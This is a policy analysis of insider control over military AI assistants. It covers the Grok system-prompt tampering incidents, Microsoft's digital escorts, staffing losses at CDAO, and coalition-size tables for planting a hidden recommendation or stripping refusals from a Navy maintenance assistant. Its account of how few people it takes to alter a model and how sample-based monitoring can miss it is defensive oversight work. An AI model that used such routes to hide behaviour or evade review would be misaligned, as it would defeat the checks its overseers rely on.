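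A vendor's engineer can become a single point of control over a model, most easily through the prompt or a filter. This requires that her account can publish changes without anyone else's approval and that the command never compares the live settings with an approved copy. Replacing the weights on a classified network is harder, unless a short-staffed command lets her do the installation, which the host organisation normally handles.

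A vendor engineer can become indispensable without doing anything wrong. Military personnel usually change posts every two or three years, so an engineer who stays for five may be the only person who remembers why a filter is set the way it is. Her colleagues will tend to accept her explanation because none of them can offer another. A civil servant who stayed as long and had the same system accounts would have the same power.

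The released contracts, the court rulings on Anthropic and the reporting on Microsoft's engineers don't describe any case of a vendor engineer covertly altering a military model in use. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the Department would probably classify any such case it found. The available evidence on what a lone engineer can do comes mostly from a public chatbot and from cloud maintenance.

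### Unreviewed changes to Grok

xAI has publicly blamed its own employees for two unapproved changes to Grok's system prompt. In the first, in February 2025, users of the social network X noticed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation," according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. xAI reverted it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because the prompts were open for anyone to read.

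A second, more conspicuous change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that the person who made it had circumvented the company's code review. xAI did not publish the wording or name the employee. The only description of the wording came from Grok, whose accounts of its own instructions are unreliable.

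The statement gives a start time but no end time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said on Thursday, May 15, that it had reversed the change. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that users found Grok apparently normal the day after the false claims began. The change therefore lasted less than two days, and probably less than one.

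Afterwards xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It promised extra checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures are sensible, though xAI already had a review process by May, and somebody got around it. In February, according to Babuschkin, the employee hadn't asked anyone.

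The incident is good evidence that one person could change the behaviour of a widely used model in production, but much weaker evidence about military systems. The bot on X was a consumer product with its own prompt, and the Department signed its first agreement with xAI two months later. A government version may have stricter controls.

Altered answers may also take longer to discover in military use. Grok had a huge public audience that could post screenshots, and its altered answers were absurd. A sailor who gets a slightly odd pump recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a hidden instruction affects one answer in 200, and the command has an engineer grade 100 randomly chosen answers each week. The chance that the engineer's sample includes at least one altered answer is about 39 percent in the first week (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and about 87 percent over four weeks. The engineer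 would still have to recognise a plausible recommendation as wrong.

Reading the prompt directly is quicker. Some military prompts could not be published on GitHub, but the vendor could send the command's staff the full text and a notice of every edit. That would at least have exposed the February and May changes, which were both visible in the instructions.

Review by colleagues gives no protection when the company itself wants the change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that in July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users complained of a rightward tilt. Nobody had to evade review to make that change. An edit that the vendor's management approved may matter as much to a military command as one by a rogue employee, and only a check on the customer's side would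 cover both.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Department's cloud systems. The Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met this rule by having "digital escorts", Americans with clearances, type the commands for the foreign engineers. The Department had relied on these escorts for nearly a decade, apparently without senior officials knowing much about them.

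An engineer in China took on a support request, then an escort in the United States picked up the request and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal cloud. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, a contractor that hired them for Microsoft, advertised one escort job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The job required a Secret clearance, but particular technical skills were only preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

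Erickson also explained that the escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. An unskilled escort may do this quite well, because watching what appears on a screen takes less knowledge than understanding a command. Clark and Wilson drew the same distinction in 1987 between keeping data secret and preventing improper changes to it.

Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort arrangement, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. The logs would help investigators after an incident. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected a malicious update to be caught eventually but had "no idea" whether that would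 happen before it did damage.

Each command formally passed through two people, an engineer and an escort. Both were working for Microsoft, the escort through a contractor, and in practice only the engineer could understand the commands. The procedure appeared to require two people to cooperate in running a harmful command, but often nobody could stop one until someone read the logs.

Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts to the government, but the security plan it submitted to the Department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to ProPublica. John Sherman, the Department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he "probably should have known about this." An authorizing official can weigh only the risks described in the paperwork, which Microsoft wrote in this case.

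Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Department systems the same month the story appeared. In August Hegseth announced a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", which is milder than the formal notice that can lead to ending a contract. ProPublica reported that he also ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about."

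New security rules introduced in September allow cloud companies to use only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology" concerned. According to ProPublica, the companies must also log who escorted whom, which commands they ran and which settings they changed. The rules are looser than Hegseth's statement in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the Department's systems.

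Congress put the ban on staff from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into law in December 2025. The act requires Hegseth to brief the defense committees by June 1, 2026, and then annually for three years. The Department did not respond when ProPublica asked in December about the audit and the investigation, so it is still unclear whether any engineer abused the access.

The September rule on skill would work well for AI if the Department extended it. As written, it covers escorts for foreign staff. A forward-deployed engineer with her own clearance presumably needs no escort, so nobody has to watch her commands, although she may have wider access than the engineers in China did. The Department would also have to decide what "technically qualified" means for a model. A person can learn to read a maintenance script, but judging a new set of weights requires test results and the knowledge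 to interpret them.

### Executives in Army uniform

Another concern is that some people serve both the vendor and the customer. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI.

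Days later, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not withdraw from business dealings with the Department. An Army spokesperson said they were not making acquisition decisions. Most of the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides interviewed liked the idea of bringing such people into uniform, but nearly all criticised the rollout. Several feared that later contracts with the executives' companies would look like favouritism.

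The Army described stricter rules when it commissioned three more executives in June 2026. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) that members must recuse themselves from anything affecting their financial interests, file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and members are "legally barred from the vendor selection process". The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said Sankar may not work on any AI program in his reserve role.

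The two accounts may both be accurate, because recusal applies to Sankar only as an Army officer. He must stay away from AI programs as a lieutenant colonel but can go on selling them to the Army as a Palantir executive. What he learns in uniform is harder to control. Miller says the members have embedded with units "in uniform, not in their civilian capacity," but no rule can keep them from remembering what those units need when they return to their companies.

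The first group's work included helping the Army decide how to send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division. Such a plan could shape the market for forward-deployed engineers, even if no specific contract is under discussion.

The executives are still an unlikely route for altering a model. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year, or about 14 working days, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*. They give advice, and nothing in the Army's description suggests they administer systems. The risk is that the Army comes to want what their companies sell, and the disclosure and recusal rules address this only where a financial interest is identifiable.

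### From supplier to buyer

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars full-time officials from taking part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests unless they have a waiver or an exemption. An ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics shows that the rule also covers the interests of the official's spouse and minor children, any organisation that employs her, and anyone with whom she is negotiating a future job. If a conflict arises, she steps aside or sells the asset.

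The last item matters most for engineers leaving the government. A CDAO employee who is discussing a job with a frontier developer may not evaluate that developer's model. The statute normally does not apply to an employee who hopes to discuss a job but has not yet begun, though she has much the same reason to favour the developer.

Vendor executives also commonly move into senior government posts. Stanley took over CDAO in early 2026 after working as an executive at Amazon Web Services and, earlier, on Project Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO*. Amazon Web Services was one of eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026. If Stanley still held Amazon stock, the conflict-of-interest statute would have barred him from that decision unless he had a waiver or exemption. If he had sold it, he would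 still have faced a separate ethics rule, under which officials should generally avoid specific matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency allows it.

*The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists other officials with similar histories. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary who can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, cofounded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Department contracts.

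People who have built military AI systems are best able to tell when a vendor's claim is implausible, so a rule that kept them out of government would weaken the checks it was meant to protect. Stanley's experience on Maven is an obvious qualification for his job. Recusal handles a conflict of interest reasonably well when the office has a competent deputy who can decide instead, but in 2025 CDAO was losing its deputies.

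### The shortage of government engineers

CDAO's troubles began with a hiring freeze early in 2025. DefenseScoop reported that Margie Palmieri, its temporary head, told staff that leaders were looking for possible exemptions. By May, current and former officials were describing an exodus, and one called CDAO "clearly in crisis." DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* names five senior people who had left, including the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, whose job, judging by the title, was the closest to checking what vendors deliver. The head of the Defense Digital Service, a team of government technologists, left with her team.

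The scale is hard to measure. CDAO did not tell DefenseScoop how many of its staff had accepted the administration's offers to resign. The Department had approved about 22,000 employees for the first round, but that figure covers the whole Department and does not show how many of them could evaluate a model. Budget documents for fiscal 2026 then showed that CDAO had abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. The documents did not make clear where the directorate's staff went.

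Leadership also turned over, with five heads in little more than a year. Radha Plumb left as chief in January 2025, Palmieri filled in, Douglas Matty took over in April and left in December, and Andrew Mapes was acting chief until Stanley arrived. During that time, the office signed its first agreements with the frontier developers and launched GenAI.mil.

Emil Michael, whose office took control of CDAO in August 2025, acknowledged that "a lot of the good talent left" because CDAO was not turning its work into usable tools. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025), he added that rebuilding was "really hard right now" because people with advanced AI skills can earn so much in private industry. His point about pay is difficult to dispute. He also had some reason to blame CDAO's earlier record, since he arrived after many of the departures had begun,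 but officials who spoke to DefenseScoop in May had also pointed to the administration's own staff cuts.

DISA, which writes the cloud rules, has had similar losses. Its director, Paul Stanton, told MeriTalk that he had won support for "surgical rehiring" into posts managers could not do without and that the agency had filled a significant number of them, though he gave no total. The services' laboratories also employ machine-learning specialists, so the Department has more expertise than CDAO's troubles alone would suggest. However, a Navy maintenance command may have no easy way to borrow it.

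Stanley gave no staffing figure in his May 2026 statement to Congress, but he reported that CDAO can now award an other transaction agreement in as little as 45 days. He said this had let it bring "top-tier engineering talent into mission workflows at speed." Since these are agreements with companies, the engineers presumably remain on company payrolls, which means the Department is filling its staff shortage partly with people whose work it needs to check.

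A command without a qualified engineer of its own could ask a second company to review the first one's changes. The reviewer would probably understand the work better than Microsoft's escorts did. But a rival has a commercial reason to find fault, and the first company may refuse to show its prompts and training methods to a competitor. A firm that sells no models would avoid both problems, but it would need to hire the people Michael says the Department cannot hire.

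## Four ways of dividing the duties, compared

A Navy command that cannot hire engineers to check a vendor's work can still limit what the vendor could do alone by choosing a suitable arrangement, since the vendor's freedom depends heavily on which of four kinds the command buys. In the first, the developer runs its model as a service. In the second, the developer builds a model that an integrator and a cloud host operate. In the third, government personnel or an integrator adapt a model whose weights anyone may download. In the fourth, a contractor does the work inside a government-owned facility, as private organisations do at the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

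### A real example of each arrangement

OpenAI's agreement for classified networks is the clearest case of a developer running everything, from training to filters. OpenAI will not install its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as the one aboard a drone. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The argument holds for weapons that must work without a connection, but a weapon with a reliable link could take orders from a model in a data center, so OpenAI still depends on its filters and contract terms to prevent this. The restriction also affects ordinary users, since a destroyer that lost its satellite link would lose its maintenance assistant.

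Claude is the example of a model that one company builds and others operate. It reached classified networks mostly through Palantir's Maven, as TechSpot notes, and according to the evidence in the San Francisco case, Anthropic could not alter or stop the copy in use. This separation between building and operating may not last, because Microsoft and Amazon both build models and run data centers.

Nvidia is the main American example of open weights. Its May 2026 agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which outsiders can inspect and modify. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that safety and security are "frankly enhanced with open-source". He has a commercial interest in that view because Nvidia sells the chips such models run on, but holding the weights does make a model easier to test. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed its agreement.

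The French defense ministry has done more with open-weight models than these two agreements show. In December 2024, its centre for data and AI expertise opened a platform called GenIAl to ministry staff, with a chat assistant and tools for translation and summaries. According to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026), the platform runs on the ministry's own infrastructure, and the centre regularly replaces its open-weight models. GenIAl passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. The centre used its own staff to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors.

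The nuclear weapons laboratories are a precedent for building military AI, though they do not yet provide an example of a military chat assistant. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but private organisations, such as the Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia, employ nearly everyone who works there. When the government changed the operator of Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff stayed, along with the buildings and the classified files. By contrast, a frontier AI developer that lost a contract would keep its engineers and could keep its model weights.

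Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads and review each other's work, so a reviewer understands the subject but works for a different employer than the designers. A laboratory director cannot withdraw a warhead from service, but federal law requires each director to report every year on the condition of the weapons, and officials must pass the report, including any doubts, to the President unchanged.

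A laboratory of this kind can host another organization's frontier model instead of training its own. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Under this arrangement, the laboratory's contractor hosts the model and OpenAI still decides how to train it.

### Mission data on the F-35

The F-35 fighter is useful evidence because its manufacturer and the government have shared the work on its software for years. Lockheed Martin writes the main software with the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the program for the government. The U.S. Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes the mission data files, which set what the sensors search for and how the aircraft identifies what they find. The files help a plane tell friend from foe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare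 Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

This split makes sense because the manufacturer knows the aircraft and the government has the intelligence on enemy radars, which changes often. In the equivalent split for the Navy's assistant, a developer would supply the model and a command would write the standing instructions, reference documents and test questions.

The government has never done its half of the work entirely on its own. In 2016 the Navy gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $323 million to develop a laboratory for building and testing the files, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Grapples With Mission Data File Issues While Approaching F-35 IOC*. The Eglin laboratory also relied on the contractor for its programming tools. In 2022 the Air Force wing that updates the files was looking for companies to help develop them (Defense Daily, 2022).

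The laboratory also tests and verifies the files it creates, according to the fiscal 2020 report of DOT&E, the operational test office that Hegseth halved in 2025. Test flights on separate aircraft provided a further check until the program office reduced or eliminated their funding. That left ground tests on equipment that DOT&E considered inadequate. Each test line had eight high-quality channels for simulating enemy radar, although the program office's own 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. DOT&E describes no tampering, but a mistake or deliberate change by government staff would have faced fewer checks after the loss of flight-test funding.

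Outside testers have had more effect on the manufacturer's half. In February 2024 the operational test team, whose members come from the United States, Britain and Australia, stopped testing software version 30R08 because of critical faults and poor stability. It allowed limited testing again in October. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, adds that the team wrote 17 fault reports on the version that year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The program had planned three iterations of 30R08 and needed at least 13.

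Yet the testers could not decide what the services accepted. While the testers worked on 30R08, the program office, the services and Lockheed Martin agreed to accept newer aircraft with a version of the software that lacked some combat functions. By the end of September 2025, customers had received 158 aircraft with the newer hardware, and none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat.

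Allies have different degrees of control over the F-35. Australia, Canada and Britain have a laboratory where they can rewrite mission data for their own operations. Jennings's *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab* describes it as a way to carry out sovereign missions quickly. Other allied users own their aircraft but cannot update the mission data without a US Air Force squadron, which took over that job in May 2026, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

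The F-35 split suits instructions and reference documents better than model weights, because an engineer can check an entry for a particular radar against intelligence about that radar but cannot check weights line by line. A command that copied this split should also label its files before handing them over. The National Interest's *The Pentagon and Lockheed Are Fighting* recounts a complaint by the F-35 program chief that government documents uploaded to one system came back with Lockheed Martin's proprietary markings.

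### France's agreement with Mistral

France has combined a national developer with its own computers. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company, on December 16, 2025 and announced it on January 8. The agreement runs for three years, and the ministry has not disclosed its value, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. All the armed services and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission may use Mistral's models, software and services.

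The ministry's defense AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. Marchandon (2026) reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that Mistral says it will deploy its products on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune models on defense data. The company therefore does the tuning, while the French state controls the computers. The published terms do not specify who may copy the weights, who approves a new version, or whether the ministry may keep running a model after the three-year agreement ends.

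The cooperation extends beyond office work. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes an earlier protocol for joint research on robotics and on models that run aboard equipment. Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the ministry was using the partnership to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic unit called Pendragon. OpenAI's refusal to put models on edge devices would exclude some of this work.

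Running the models on French computers protects the ministry against a foreign supplier or government cutting off access. It protects much less against a Mistral engineer altering a model during tuning. Changing supplier may become easier if France's arms procurement agency succeeds in its review of contract clauses. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the agency wants to force contractors to build systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own agency.

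### Two changes, five versions of the arrangements

Two improper changes to the Navy's assistant show how these arrangements differ. In one, a vendor's engineer secretly makes the assistant recommend manufacturer A's pumps whenever a fault report contains a certain phrase. In the other, a senior officer with an inspection due orders the assistant to stop refusing requests to falsify inspection records. The measure for each change is the smallest coalition, meaning the fewest people and organisations who could carry it through to users.

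The count includes everyone who must act for the change to happen, even if they are deceived. The assumptions are that all Department staff belong to one organisation, that nobody steals a password, and that the officer who gives the order can also give the Department's approval. Where an integrator can choose among models, it can send requests to one that refuses less. The open-weights arrangement has two rows, one where government personnel adapt the model and one where an integrator does, because the difference matters a great deal.

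| Arrangement | Who can change live instructions and filters | Who makes new weights | Who must act before new weights reach sailors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run service | Developer | Developer | Developer, under an earlier security approval |
| Developer builds, others operate | Integrator | Developer | Host installs, an official approves, integrator switches over |
| Open weights, government office adapts | The office | The office, from the publisher's release | The office, under an earlier security approval |
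| Open weights, integrator adapts | Integrator | Integrator, from the publisher's release | Integrator, under an earlier security approval |
| Government-owned laboratory | Laboratory's contractor | Laboratory's contractor | Laboratory's contractor, under an earlier security approval |

Each result below gives the number of people, then the number of organisations. "With reviewers" means that every company or office making a change needs two of its own people to make it.

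| Arrangement and route | Hidden behaviour | Hidden behaviour, with reviewers | Refusals removed | Refusals removed, with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run service | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Developer builds, others operate, through the integrator's instructions | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Developer builds, others operate, through new weights | 4 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 7 / 4 |
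| Open weights, government office adapts | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Open weights, integrator adapts | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Government-owned laboratory | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |

Most of the rows are identical because the count depends on who can change the live system, not on how many companies take part. For example, four organisations must act before new Claude weights reach the classified network, but an integrator's administrator can produce much the same pump recommendations by adding one line to the standing instructions. The split arrangement therefore scores no better than a developer-run service, although an added instruction is easier to find than altered weights.

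Of the four arrangements, a government office that works from open weights protects best against the vendor's insider and worst against the officer. The only vendor left is the publisher of the weights, whose engineer would have to plant the behaviour in a public release, and the behaviour would have to survive the office's own tuning. The officer needs only one subordinate with the right account, or nobody if she has that account herself. Adding a reviewer raises the number of people needed to three, but they all work for the Department and may all report to the same commander.

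The numbers also don't reflect how much each participant knows. The vendor's insider needs cooperation from people who don't know what they are approving, so she may be the only one who has to intend harm. By contrast, an engineer told to train the model to stop refusing requests about inspection records can see what the change does, although the officer could give an innocent reason for it, such as that sailors need help correcting honest errors.

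If a release officer at the Navy command had to approve every change, including edits to instructions and filters, hiding a behaviour in the model would take at least two people in two organisations under every arrangement. She would do less to prevent the improper order, because the officer giving it may outrank her. Requiring the vendor's consent can obstruct the officer giving the order, but it does nothing to stop the vendor's own engineer from hiding a behaviour.

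The laboratories' practice of reviewing each other's work could help against both the hidden behaviour and the improper order. If a second laboratory had to approve each change, inserting the hidden behaviour would require two people in two organisations, and carrying out the improper order would require three people in three organisations. The reviewers would work for neither the first contractor nor the command, but they would not be fully independent, because the same government department pays both laboratories.

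### Whether a vendor should have a veto

The Department holds that a private contractor cannot dictate how the government uses its tools for national security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. Some vendors agree. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in May 2026 that decisions about deployment and use were not his company's business, and that the defense ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier. He told AFP's *IA et défense* (2026) that Mistral is responsible for choosing whom it works with and for guaranteeing its customers' sovereignty over their weapons. This view suits Mistral commercially, since defense brings in 10 to 15 percent of its revenue, but it is also the traditional view of an arms supplier's role.

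TechSpot reports that the Department has called mass surveillance and autonomous weapons illegal uses and asked companies to trust its oversight. The claim about weapons is too strong, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review.

Anthropic defended its ban on fully autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds, saying that today's frontier models are not "reliable enough" for them. A manufacturer is well placed to make this sort of judgment, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum speed. The Department can reply that its own testers should decide whether a weapon works, but the strength of that argument depends on the quality of its testing.

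OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and set its limits through the way it delivers the model. The Decoder points out that Anthropic wanted human oversight before a weapon acts, while OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of human responsibility for the use of force, which somebody could assign afterwards.

OpenAI claims that its agreement also guards against later changes that would loosen the limits, because it refers to the law and policy "as they exist today". The text it published only partly supports this. The clause on testing cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date. The clause on directing weapons bans the practice wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" but gives no date, so a government lawyer could argue that the ban changes with the policy.

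Critics of both sides, including Jessica Tillipman, want Congress and the courts to set the limits instead of leaving them to private negotiation. Heidy Khlaaf similarly objects to companies settling questions of life and death.

None of these positions deals adequately with the pump engineer. The Department's refusal to accept a vendor veto over how it uses a model leaves the vendor's staff just as able to alter the model. Anthropic's contractual bans did not cover tampering by its own employees. OpenAI's control of the safety stack helps against outside misuse but gives its engineers more opportunities to change the live system. A statute could address the problem directly by requiring an outside release check and tamper-proof logs, provided the Department had people able to do the checking.

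The arrangements differ more on the improper order. "No veto over lawful operations" does not literally cover an order to help falsify records, which is unlawful. But if the Department alone decides what is lawful, the officer's own account of her order may go unchallenged. Anthropic's two bans would not have covered inspection records. The stronger obstacle in its arrangement was that the refusals were in the model's weights, so removing them completely would have required a new version from the company. OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to this case because one of its engineers or researchers would have to agree. Even so, an officer on a platform with several models can tell her sailors to use another one.

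A law against the order would bind the officer whichever model she used. It would give the engineer a reason to refuse that didn't depend on company policy, and the House draft's protection for people who report incidents would make refusing safer. But the law would usually be enforced only after somebody noticed a violation, and Congress could also write a law that permits what the critics fear.

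The Department's case is strongest against letting a vendor stop an approved model in the middle of an operation. It is much weaker against requiring someone outside the command to agree before anyone makes a model refuse less, because the approved version keeps running while that person decides. The outsider could work for the vendor or for a government office that doesn't report to the commander. Choosing someone from the government office would answer the objection about unelected companies.

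Such a rule would sometimes cause harm. If the assistant refused to discuss battle short while a ship was under fire, the ship could lose power before an outside signature arrived. An emergency exception would solve this, but it would also be the easiest way to get an improper order through. The exception would be safer if it expired after a day and automatically notified the outside office, though an officer could still use it to get a single falsified record.

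### What the extra checks cost

Every added approval takes time. If four organisations each need five working days to approve a new version and act one after another, it takes four weeks to reach users, and the developer may have released another by then. But slow approvals are not the main cause of every delay. The F-35's 30R08 software had still not reached squadrons more than 45 months after its first development flight, and DOT&E mostly blames faults in the software and a shortage of test resources. In 2020, when the program was trying to deliver every six months, the final versions got little or no testing, and units in the field found the problems instead.

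Government control may also mean a weaker model. The strongest commercial models generally do not have open weights, and US law normally bars the Department from using Chinese models. France already had a successful open-weight platform when it signed with Mistral, which suggests that the ministry thought it needed more than its own staff could provide. But France also wants to support a national champion, so the decision may not reflect a gap in quality. For a narrow job such as engine maintenance, a weaker model with good examples may be enough.

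Staff are harder to find than computers. The F-35 test team planned nine cybersecurity tests for fiscal 2025 and carried out three, mainly because it had lost so many people. A government-owned laboratory would concentrate scarce specialists in one place and keep them when the operator changed. This is probably its main advantage over a command that tries to build its own team. The laboratory would take years to set up and would still have to compete with private salaries.

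Adding signatures can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. If a sailor follows a bad recommendation and wrecks an engine, the developer can blame the integrator's instructions, the integrator can blame the command's examples, and the command can point to an authorizing official who judged only the system's security. Each party may have assumed that another had tested the assistant's answers. Making one named official responsible for accepting or refusing the assistant's behaviour would reduce the confusion without removing the other checks.

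That official also needs a budget that the office she checks cannot cut. The F-35 program office was responsible for both the delivery schedule and the money for flight-testing mission data, and it cut the test flights.
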